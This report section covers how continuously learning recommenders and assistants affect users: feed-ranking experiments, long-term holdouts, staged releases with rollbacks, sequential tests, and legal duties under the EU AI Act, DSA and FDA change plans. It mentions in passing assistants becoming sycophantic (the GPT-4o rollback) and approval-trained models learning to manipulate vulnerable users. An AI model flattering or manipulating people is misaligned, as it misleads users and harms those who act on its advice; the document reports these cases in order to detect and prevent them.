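Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four. One system offered three videos that took the same side as the last video and one that opposed it, while the other offered two of each. The last experiment showed people fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

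In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, Liu, Hu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations on an imitation of the site affected which videos people chose and how long they watched, but did not substantially change their attitudes. This is good evidence that a single session of recommendations does not radicalise the typical viewer. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, however, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of a year of recommendations, and the researchers do not rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. The imitation also drew its suggestions from a fixed network of videos, so no model was learning from the participants.

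Re-ranking real feeds produced small but measurable changes in users' feelings toward the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for undemocratic practices and hostility to the other party, and flagged any post with at least four. A browser extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for one treatment group and added more of them for another. Each treatment group had its own control group.

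The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 points warmer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 for the first group). Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were reading, but the effect had disappeared by the final survey. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

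The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 9,386 adults to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative ranking methods. It ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. One method promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

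Across all five methods, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The changes did not affect wellbeing, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD). The news method reduced hostility and worsened the experience more than the average method did.

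The hostility result is fragile. Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the effects existed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Three of the ten outcomes reached the threshold, which is more than chance would normally produce, but the hostility result passed it by a smaller margin than the result for users' experience. The short surveys the team placed in people's feeds showed no effects, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

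### Why the findings disagree

| Experiment | Time | Comparison | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | One sitting | Engagement-ranked tweets against recent ones | Feelings about the other side 0.17 SD worse |
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | 15–30 minutes | Slanted videos against balanced ones | No substantial change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts against the usual feed | Warmth to the other party up 2.1 or down 2.5 points |
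| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | Policy views move 0.12 SD when switched on, no comparable effect when switched off |
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Chronological feed against algorithmic feed | No significant change in attitudes |
| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | Five new ranking methods against the usual feed | Hostility between parties down 0.027 SD |

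Much of the disagreement over how ranking affects users comes from measuring different outcomes. Ranking strongly affects what people see and moderately affects how they feel as they read it. It has a small effect on their opinions and hardly changes their party loyalty or general wellbeing. A critic who cites the anger in a feed and a company that cites its users' stable life satisfaction can both be right.

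Longer experiments did not consistently find larger effects. The anger in the Piccardi study faded within days, whereas the accounts that people followed in the X experiment kept influencing their feeds. Effects seem to persist when a brief reaction leads to something that lasts, such as a subscription, a habit or a saved memory.

The results also depend on the comparison group. A chronological feed replaces the algorithm's selections with other material, and in the 2020 study it increased untrustworthy content while reducing incivility on Facebook. Those changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one part of the feed, and about a third of the posts were political, so they had a better chance of finding an effect. Their 2.1-point figure also covers only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5-point figure in the six-month study partly reflects people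 cooling towards their own side.

Small effects are also hard to tell from none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% threshold, an experiment needs roughly:

people in each group = 16 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD requires about 17,800 people per group. Asking the same people the same questions beforehand reduces this to about 6,400 per group if the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8.

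Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as in the tests for flattery. If a change makes 2% of users worse off by one standard deviation (SD), the average moves by only 0.02 SD, which every experiment in the table could have missed.

### Compulsive use and younger users

Time on an app is a poor measure of compulsive use. In the Piccardi study, people had their X feed open for an average of 43.8 minutes a day, but the median was 19.2 minutes, so a minority of heavy users accounted for much of the total. Some of them may have been journalists using X for work. Use becomes compulsive when someone repeatedly tries and fails to cut down, or loses sleep or neglects other things because of it.

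The closest evidence in these experiments that people have trouble stopping is that Twitter's algorithm kept them on the site longer while choosing political tweets they valued less. This shows that time and satisfaction can diverge, but a person can read a few unwelcome tweets and still stop easily. An operator could get better evidence by, for example, counting how often people override a time limit they set themselves, or reopen the app within five minutes of closing it, and asking a random sample whether they had wanted to stop.

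Three of these teams (Milli, Piccardi and Stray) recruited only adults, and none of the six experiments in the table reports results for children. Their reassuring averages on wellbeing therefore cannot show that a feed is safe for a fourteen-year-old. Experiments with minors need stricter rules. An operator could randomly assign some teenagers, with their consent and a parent's, to a version that is calmer or adapts more slowly than the one they already use. The operator should not assign anyone to a more engaging version to test whether that version is harmful.

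### Assistants used for weeks

An assistant could make its users dependent or lonely, or gradually change their beliefs, and these effects take longer than one conversation to develop. The experiments on sycophancy described earlier mostly measured a single decision or discussion. Jain, Park and colleagues followed 38 students for two weeks, but they studied how the conversations changed the models' answers rather than their effect on the students. The chat logs of people with delusions include some very harmful conversations, but without a comparison group we cannot tell how those people would have fared otherwise.

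Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't show whether the assistant caused the differences between them. Suppose people who talk to an assistant for an hour a day score 0.4 points higher on a four-point loneliness scale than people who use it for ten minutes. The assistant may be replacing their friends, or lonely people may have more reason to use it.

Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly encouraging some people to change their use. Suppose half of the users receive an optional reminder to take a break, and after eight weeks they average 30 minutes a day instead of 40 and score 2.15 for loneliness instead of 2.20. Then:

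effect of ten minutes = change in loneliness / change in use = 0.05 / 10 minutes = 0.05 points per ten minutes

At that rate, the extra 50 minutes a day would explain 0.25 points of the 0.4-point gap, and the rest would reflect who chooses to use the assistant heavily. The calculation assumes that each extra minute has the same effect and that the reminder affects loneliness only by reducing use. If the reminder also prompted people to phone a friend, the calculation would overstate the assistant's effect. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the experiment would need about 3,100 people in each group.

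Measuring changes in belief requires questioning users before their first conversation. An operator could ask volunteers how certain they are about 20 claims with known answers, including some close to subjects they often discuss, and repeat the questions after two and four months. Switching off the assistant's memory for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers would show whether an assistant that remembers their opinions makes them more certain of false ones.

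### A measurement plan for an operator

Unlike outside researchers, an operator controls the training system and has access to every user. It can therefore run longer experiments and directly vary how the system adapts.

#### A long-term holdout

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older version for months while everyone else gets the updates. It detects gradual changes that individual A/B tests miss. Suppose 70% of users say they are satisfied, and each fortnightly release lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting the effect of one release would take more than 3 million survey responses in each group. After 26 releases the difference is 2.6 points, and about 5,000 responses in each group would be enough.

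The holdout should include a share of new accounts from their first day. Existing users have already followed accounts and formed habits under the adaptive system, so moving them to an older version measures only the effect of switching it off. The X experiment suggests that the effect of switching off can be close to zero even when switching on has an effect.

Six months is a sensible minimum for the holdout, since Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. A recommender that never learned about new clips would soon be useless, so its holdout version could keep the original design and goals but retrain weekly. Urgent safety fixes should go to everyone, including users in the holdout.

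The holdout will still understate some effects. Its users see posts by creators who have adapted to the main system, and they talk to friends who use the main system. Comparing whole regions would capture more of this influence, but there would be far fewer independent units, and regions differ in many other ways.

#### Surveys and the people who leave

The operator should survey both groups at the start and then regularly. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* describes a plan for the six-month experiment with full surveys at zero, two and four months, and one to three questions in the feed in between. Useful topics include satisfaction, regret, sleep, loneliness and attempts to cut down. Response rates will fall. That experiment received 16,823 responses to its first survey and 3,739 to its last.

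Losing participants biases the comparison if one version drives away more people than the other. Suppose each version starts with 1,000 users. The adaptive version keeps 900, of whom 630 (70%) are satisfied, and the holdout keeps 950, of whom 646 (68%) are satisfied. The adaptive version may have the higher rate only because its unhappiest users left.

The operator can check by removing 50 people from the holdout's results, so that both groups have 900. If those 50 were all satisfied, the holdout's rate falls to 66.2%, and if they were all dissatisfied, it rises to 71.8%. Among people who would stay with either version, the adaptive version's true advantage is therefore between −1.8 and +3.8 percentage points, so the operator can't claim an improvement. These limits, called Lee bounds, assume that nobody who left the holdout would have stayed with the adaptive version. Gauthier and colleagues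 used them to check that dropouts did not explain their results.

#### Results for vulnerable groups

The operator should define vulnerable groups before the experiment begins, using data collected earlier. If it defines "heavy users" by their use during the experiment, the adaptive version may turn some people into heavy users, and the heavy users of the two versions will no longer be comparable. Reasonable categories include minors, the heaviest 5% of users in the previous month, and people who reported low mood in the first survey and agreed to this use of their answers.

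Small groups need to be recruited separately, as with the later check on approval, because detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people on each version.

#### Changing only the speed

The holdout shows the combined effect of every change since it began. To isolate the effect of adaptation, the operator can run several copies of the recommender with the same goal, catalogue and amount of exploration, and vary only the delay before user signals take effect. Each copy must train only on data from its own users, or the slower copies will learn from users of the faster ones. The groups should also be the same size, since a copy with more training data would have an advantage.

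A recommender learns about both the person and the items, and a test of update speed needs to delay each kind of learning separately. Otherwise, a fast version might do better simply because it finds new clips sooner. For example, a video app could test all four combinations of fast and delayed learning for six months, measuring daily viewing and the share of users who regret the time they spent.

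| | Learns about items every 10 minutes | Learns about items daily |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns about the viewer every 10 minutes** | 60 minutes, 24% regret | 59 minutes, 24% regret |
| **Learns about the viewer daily** | 57 minutes, 20% regret | 56 minutes, 20% regret |

In this example, learning quickly about the viewer adds three minutes of viewing and four points of regret, while learning quickly about items adds one minute and no regret. The operator could keep item updates fast and slow down updates about the viewer, which would reduce viewing time by 5%. An ordinary A/B test of the fastest system against the slowest would have shown only that both viewing and regret went up.

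Before trusting the results, the engineers should check that the delays work. They can run automated accounts that suddenly switch to a different kind of clip, as in the YouTube audit, and count how many clips it takes for each version's recommendations to change. If the "daily" version's recommendations change within minutes, some other part of the system, such as the list of recently watched clips, is still adapting.

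The same test works for an assistant with memory. The assistant could start using new notes about users in their next conversation for one group and after a week for another, with the same model and rules for saving notes in both groups. Corrections, deletions and safety information such as allergies should take effect immediately for everyone.

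## Releasing, monitoring and reversing frequent updates

A six-month holdout can reveal harm that develops slowly, but at its fastest update rate, Composer would go through nearly 900 versions in that time. The operator has to decide within hours whether to release each version, and be able to reverse a bad release quickly.

### The release procedure

1. Fix what may change. Engineers write down which parts of the system an update may alter, and by how much. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes software that gradually fades the inputs to production models. It can touch only inputs that engineers have designated, within set limits on scope, rate and duration. An assistant's operator might allow new weights but no new tools, memory rules or system prompt in the same release, so that a fault has fewer possible causes.

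2. Run blocking safety tests. Failing one stops the release, however good the other results are. Until the GPT‑4o rollback, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, so a poor result did not necessarily stop a launch.

3. Run the new version unseen beside the old one. In a shadow deployment, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains, engineers log the new version's answers to live requests but show users only the old version's. They can find crashes, slow replies and sudden changes in refusals, but not how users would have reacted. They also have to disconnect the new version's tools, or an agent might send every email twice.

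4. Expose a small share of users. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

5. Widen in stages, each long enough for users to react.

6. Watch the guardrail metrics at every stage, using limits and a comparison group chosen beforehand. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests including data leaks and unusual patterns of tool use.

7. Roll back on a preset trigger. Software returns users to the old version as soon as a metric crosses its limit, and people investigate afterwards.

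Companies often publish only part of how they release, monitor and reverse updates. For example, *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an initial A/B test followed by incremental deployment.

Imagine an assistant with 10 million conversations a day, and an update that causes harm in one conversation in 1,000.

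| Share on the new version | Duration | Conversations | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 4,200 | 4 |
| 10% | 2 hours | 83,000 | 83 |
| 50% | 2 hours | 417,000 | 417 |

Releasing the update to everyone at once would cause about 2,080 harmful cases in the same five hours. If monitoring recognises half the harmful cases, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one in the first hour of a staged release. The engineers can then stop the release before the second stage if somebody checks the case promptly.

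The first group should be a new random sample each time, so that the same 1% of users are not always the first exposed to faults. The operator should exclude known minors from it. On a five-hour cycle, the next version is ready just as the current one reaches all users, so these stages cannot detect harm that takes days to appear.

### Who may stop a release

Stopping a release should require less authority than continuing it. Any engineer on duty should be able to stop one, and so should the monitoring software, but restarting it should require approval from someone who did not build the update. A needless stop delays the update by a few hours, while a fault that reaches all users can do harm that a rollback can't undo.

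People tend to hesitate even when a rule requires them to stop an experiment. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes experiment owners waiting for more data or for guardrail metrics to settle. If they keep testing a version they should have abandoned under the rule, it gets more chances to look successful by luck. Perini and colleagues recommend that software carry out the decision and defer it only if a data-quality check specified in advance fails.

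### What the speed adds up to

A five-hour cycle gives about 34 releases a week. If each has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one in *n* releases is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that the tests miss, the chance that at least one such fault has been released is 29% after a week and 63% after 100 releases, or about 21 days. To reduce the chance over 100 releases to 5%, the tests could miss a fault in only about one release in 2,000.

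The formula assumes that faults are independent, which is unlikely. If the tests miss flattery, several versions in a row may carry the same fault. The chance of at least one faulty release is then below 63%, but the fault lasts longer. Each version is also the starting point for the next, so if engineers take three days to notice a fault, they may have to discard the 14 versions released since.

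### Comparing with more than the last version

Suppose the rules let the refusal rate for harmful requests fall by 0.2 percentage points with each release. If 34 releases in a row use the full allowance, the rate falls by 6.8 points, say from 99% to 92.2%, even though every release passes. Meta's ceiling on win rates has the same weakness. A second rule limiting the total loss to one point from a fixed, fully tested version would block the sixth release.

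As with a long-term holdout, the larger difference is also much easier to detect. Testers need about 140 requests per version instead of 40,000.

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it with a diagnostic model that had two scores, one for identifying sick patients and one for identifying healthy ones. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. Each update the simulated manufacturer proposed lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The score that fell alternated, so every two updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, both scores ended well below where they began.

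Comparing updates only with the first version caused a different problem. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A model could lose much of its improvement and still beat the original, so this policy was almost the same as approving everything. Policies that compared each update with all previously approved versions controlled the decline in the first simulation and were much steadier in the second. They were also more cautious, and in the second simulation the policy that compared updates only with the last version had the best average performance.

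An operator that releases 34 versions a week can't easily test each new version against all the earlier ones. A reasonable compromise is to compare it with the current version, a fixed baseline and the best version so far. All of them should answer the same recent requests, because old scores may reflect easier requests.

### Harms too rare to appear in tests

If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%, which allows up to 10,000 harmful cases in 10 million conversations. Lowering that to 10 cases would take 3 million trials without a failure.

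Testers can set a much lower limit if they know where failures occur. Suppose only one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the failure happens only in those conversations. If testers run all 3,000 trials on such conversations and see no failures, the limit is about 10 cases in 10 million conversations overall. This calculation does not cover failures that also happen elsewhere, such as in conversations about exam stress. If the judge recognises only half of the failures, every limit doubles.

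Testing 34 versions on the same 3,000 prompts gives less evidence than 102,000 independent trials, because every test has the same gaps. Testers should keep some prompts to compare versions and replace the rest regularly.

### Looking at the results every hour

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if engineers check the results once, at a time they chose in advance. During a release, they check every hour and are tempted to act as soon as a difference becomes significant. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. *Peeking with PEAK* (2024) warns that someone who repeats a standard test indefinitely will eventually find an effect that does not exist.

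*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effect and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. With this repeated checking, ordinary tests produced far too many false positives. Tests designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

A group sequential test checks the data a limited number of times and sets a stopping threshold for each check. Perini and colleagues' version stops when the data make eventual success either very likely or very unlikely. They applied it to about 2,000 Meta experiments, checking daily from the fifth day and aiming for a 10% false positive rate. They also corrected for the fact that the same users came back each day, so an extra day added less information than a day of new users would have. The average experiment took about 8 days instead of 14, which is still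 far too slow to approve each version on a five-hour cycle.

Guardrail metrics need a test that engineers can stop at any moment. One method uses an e-value, a number that grows as evidence against an assumption accumulates. This method keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks the results (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

Suppose an operator accepts serious complaints in up to 1% of conversations and wants to catch a rise to 2%. The e-value starts at 1. Each conversation with a serious complaint multiplies it by 2 (2%/1%), and each conversation without one multiplies it by about 0.99 (98%/99%). The operator rolls back the update if the e-value reaches 20. If conversations are independent and the true rate is 1% or less, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. Ten complaints in the first 390 conversations would take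 the e-value to about 22 and trigger a rollback.

With 34 releases a week, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each could mean 1.7 needless rollbacks a week, and engineers would soon ignore the alarm. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduces this to at most one about every seven months. If complaints really have risen to 2%, the alarm then goes off after about 1,800 conversations instead of 800, a delay of seconds or minutes for a large product.

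### Telling drift from a fault

Guardrail metrics can also worsen without a new release, because users or their circumstances change. A drift detector automatically checks for such changes. ADWIN, a common detector, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older ones when they differ significantly from the newer ones. The detector cannot identify the cause, and a broken data feed can look much like a change in people's tastes.

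A fixed set of test requests helps to identify why live results have worsened. If the deployed assistant's answers to them change, something in the system has changed, perhaps a tool or a memory rule. If the answers stay the same while live results worsen, users have probably started making requests that the tests don't cover. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends monitoring which tools agents call and repeating the stress tests when the pattern changes.

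Retraining is not always the right response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that retrains a model only if a detector has fired, accuracy has dropped by a set amount, and the true outcomes are known for at least 70% of the training examples. Otherwise, it alerts a person. The new model first handles 20% of requests, then all of them. Meanwhile, the old model stays ready, and the software scores its outputs without showing them to users.

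The software rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data look corrupted. After corruption, it blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a long waiting period ends. Disagreement between the two models is not enough for a rollback, because after a real change, a correct new model may disagree with an outdated one about almost everything.

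Sadeghian and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones on 13 data streams, including electricity and airline data. When retraining needed few resources, the policies that retrained most readily did best. Removing the trial stage, which also removed rollback, improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with subtle data corruption, the procedure usually rolled back after the corruption began, but it scored about 8% below a policy that retrained whenever the detector fired. It beat all the main alternatives on only four streams, and only when retraining needed many resources.

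These results show that release gates keep a better model from users while it waits for approval. But the score counted every wrong prediction equally. Faster learning justifies a wrong guess about a flight delay, but not dangerous advice to someone in a crisis. A recommender whose mistakes are small and quickly visible can therefore use lighter gates than an assistant that gives medical advice.

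### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends treating the model, its input definitions, its search indexes and its data transformations as one unit. For example, a new version might have re-encoded every user's notes for searching. If engineers restore only the old model, it will search an index it cannot read properly and retrieve the wrong notes. They need a record of which versions of all these parts worked together. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical agents, adds a check of the system's state after the earlier version is restored.

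Engineers should also practise. OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o took about a day, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

#### Memories

Notes that a withdrawn version saved about users can keep influencing the assistant. If a flattering version saved "has an exceptional business plan", the restored version will read that note in the user's next conversation.

Every note should therefore record which version wrote it. After a rollback, the software can suspend the notes that the withdrawn version inferred, while keeping the notes users explicitly asked for and any corrections or deletions users made. The restored version can then reread the conversations and write new notes, without treating the faulty replies as evidence. Users will temporarily lose some useful notes. Suspending a safety fact such as an allergy could be dangerous, so the assistant should keep using it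 and ask the user to confirm it.

A rollback also does nothing for people who have already acted on bad advice. If the fault affected medical or financial answers, the operator should use the logs to find the users who received those answers and tell them about the fault.

#### Logs

By default, the operator should exclude the withdrawn version's conversations and ratings from training. It also has to check which later versions were trained on them. For example, if a new version is released every five hours and engineers discover that version 41 is faulty 20 hours after its release, versions 42 to 45 may have been trained on its conversations, so the safe version to restore is 40.

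Investigators still need the logs to find the cause and write new tests. The operator can keep a copy with personal details removed, access limited to a few people and a fixed deletion date. If a user asks the operator to delete a conversation, the operator should delete it from this copy too.

### When a changed model needs new safety tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. It publishes a further analysis if it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and inform the board.

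A company on a five-hour cycle would make about 440 to 880 releases between one such report and the next. The trigger for a new public analysis also depends on capability, so an update that made a model less likely to refuse, but no more capable, would not by itself require one. Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards in line with the latest report or reporting noteworthy changes, which would catch some of these cases later.

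Anthropic's earlier rules were stricter about release decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still tied deployment to capability thresholds, and a model that passed one needed stronger safeguards and a follow-up assessment. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The current policy includes a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but that review would not stop a particular release.

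An operator that updates every few hours needs a rule for small changes as well. It could run a short set of blocking tests on every version and the full set whenever one of these happens:

- a week has passed since the last full test
- the model has moved beyond a set distance from the last fully tested version
- the update adds a tool, a source of training data or a new way of using memory
- users' requests have changed enough to trigger the drift detector.

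Regulators of medical devices use a related idea when they approve a plan for future changes in advance.

### Slower shared updates and faster personal ones

An operator could avoid much of this pressure by updating the shared weights monthly and letting each user's memory or personal adapter change immediately. A bad personal change affects one person, who can undo it. Monthly updates leave time to run a two-week A/B test and a full set of safety tests on the shared model.

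Releasing less often reduces the number of faults that reach users only because it leaves more time for testing. Suppose each five-hour batch of changes has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that quick tests miss. A month contains 144 batches, so engineers introduce about 1.4 such faults a month, whether they release the batches separately or together. If two weeks of testing finds 80% of those faults, about 0.3 a month reach users.

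Monthly releases with two weeks of testing also delay good changes. The average improvement reaches users about a month after engineers make it. If it corrects a wrong answer that 500 people receive each day, about 15,000 people get the wrong answer before the fix arrives. Urgent safety fixes therefore need a faster route, preferably a filter or rule outside the model that engineers can test and remove separately. The training data will also be older by the time of release, and older data made Meta's chat characters less engaging.

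Personalizing the assistant for each user also has drawbacks. Many people may each have to teach it the same thing, and memory can make it more sycophantic. Testers also have to try each shared release with many different memories.

The slower schedule still looks like the better default for most assistants, because a fault in the shared weights reaches every user and may be hard to notice. Coding is a plausible exception when automatic tests can check most of the work within minutes. A recommender may need fast updates about new items but slower ones about each viewer if the operator's own tests link fast personal learning to viewer regret.

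## Meeting legal duties when a system keeps changing

Legal approval normally applies to one version of a product, but a product that learns from its users keeps changing. Requiring a new approval for every version would end live adaptation, while approving all later versions at once would provide little assurance of safety. Some laws therefore let regulators approve a range of future changes in advance. Others place duties on the service that apply whichever version is running.

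### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

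Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts changes to a learning system that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the provider must also have assessed those changes at the start. The provider can't assess weights that don't exist yet, so in practice it has to assess the limits on future versions and the procedure that produces them.

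Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and learns from interview results. Its documentation could allow monthly retraining as long as the error rate for each group of applicants stays within two percentage points of the assessed version's. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. If the company starts offering the software for promotion decisions, the intended purpose has changed and the exemption no longer applies.

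Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. In the hiring example, suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have taken a career break, but the software picks only two of them for the 50 interviews. Even if 40% of such applicants would do well, there is a 36% chance that neither of these two does, and the next version may then rank the whole group lower. Interviewing ten more applicants from this group, chosen at random, cuts the chance that none does well to about 0.2%.

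Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. Recital 155 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives systems that continue to learn as one reason for this monitoring. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights.

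The 2026 amendments postponed these high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date must meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. It is an open question whether months of learning can count as such a change.

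### Where ordinary recommenders and assistants stand

Most of the systems in the earlier sections are outside the high-risk class. Annex III lists systems that target job advertisements or filter applications, but not video, music or shopping recommenders, or general chat and coding assistants. A listed system can be exempt if, for example, it only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* sets out. This profiling rule applies only to listed systems, so a video app can profile its viewers without becoming high-risk.

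CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system can also become high-risk after release, when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area, and that general-purpose and agentic systems are especially hard to classify. An employer that sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants can take on the provider's duties.

The Act's prohibitions still apply to systems outside the class. One bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm by distorting people's behaviour, whether that distortion is the technique's objective or only its effect. The ban could apply to an assistant that is trained on approval and learns to manipulate vulnerable users, as the models in Williams and Carroll's experiments did. However, it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is debatable whether it covers manipulation that no engineer intended.

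The Act also has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and applying them again requires deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses two approaches. One directly compares the models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions. The other uses indirect measures of how the model was altered. Direct comparison looks safer, because a handful of harmful examples weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' tests, and that change would be tiny by most indirect measures.

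### A change plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed advance approval the furthest. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again, if it follows the plan and documents its work (Mondaq). The Federal Register (2024) announced the final guidance for AI-enabled devices, and the agency issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

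A plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The table shows these parts for an invented device that finds fractures on X-rays and for the travel company's booking assistant from earlier.

| Part | Fracture detector | Booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Weights, to handle images from new scanners | Weights, once a month, using bookings checked against the database |
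| What may not change | The patients and the diagnosis it is for | Tools, memory rules and the subjects it advises on |
| How each change is tested | On 2,000 unseen images with confirmed diagnoses, with separate limits for each scanner | On 3,000 unseen bookings and 1,000 harmful requests, against a fixed baseline |
| Expected benefit | Fewer missed fractures on new scanners | Fewer wrong bookings |
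| Main risk | More false alarms on old scanners | Shorter replies that leave out fare conditions |

The protocol must specify an exact pass mark. If the company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of bookings are wrong, a new version can make at most 8 mistakes in the 3,000 tests. A version whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% has about a 4% chance of passing. If engineers try ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 32%, so the plan should also limit the number of attempts or require new test cases for each.

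#### What an assistant's plan would need

Limits on change are easy to write for flight booking, because the database shows whether the assistant succeeded. A general assistant also gives advice on illness, money and family quarrels, where there is often no agreed answer to test against. Its operator would first have to separate the uses where behaviour may change, each with a measurable limit, from those where an update must leave behaviour unchanged. Refusals, flattery and replies to people in distress belong in the second group, and their tests need a fixed baseline.

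The plan would also have to cover memory. The FDA's guidance distinguishes changes that are the same on every device from changes that vary by hospital or patient. Stored notes are closer to the second kind, so the plan's limits would have to hold no matter what notes a user has.

Finally, someone has to approve the plan and check that the company follows it. The FDA does this for medical devices, but no regulator has a comparable procedure for general assistants. A company could voluntarily publish a plan and have an outside auditor compare it with the release logs. That would be weaker than legal authorisation, but it would show outsiders when a release went beyond the plan.

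### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) holds platforms responsible for what their recommenders do over time, rather than approving each version. Under Article 27, a platform must state the main parameters of its recommender, explain their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change them. If training gives watch time much more weight than before, a year-old explanation may no longer be accurate.

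Further duties apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess systemic risks, including risks to minors and to mental health, and to reduce those risks effectively. They must carry out the assessment every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A recommender that updates every ten minutes has 52,560 versions a year, so a useful assessment has to examine how the system learns.

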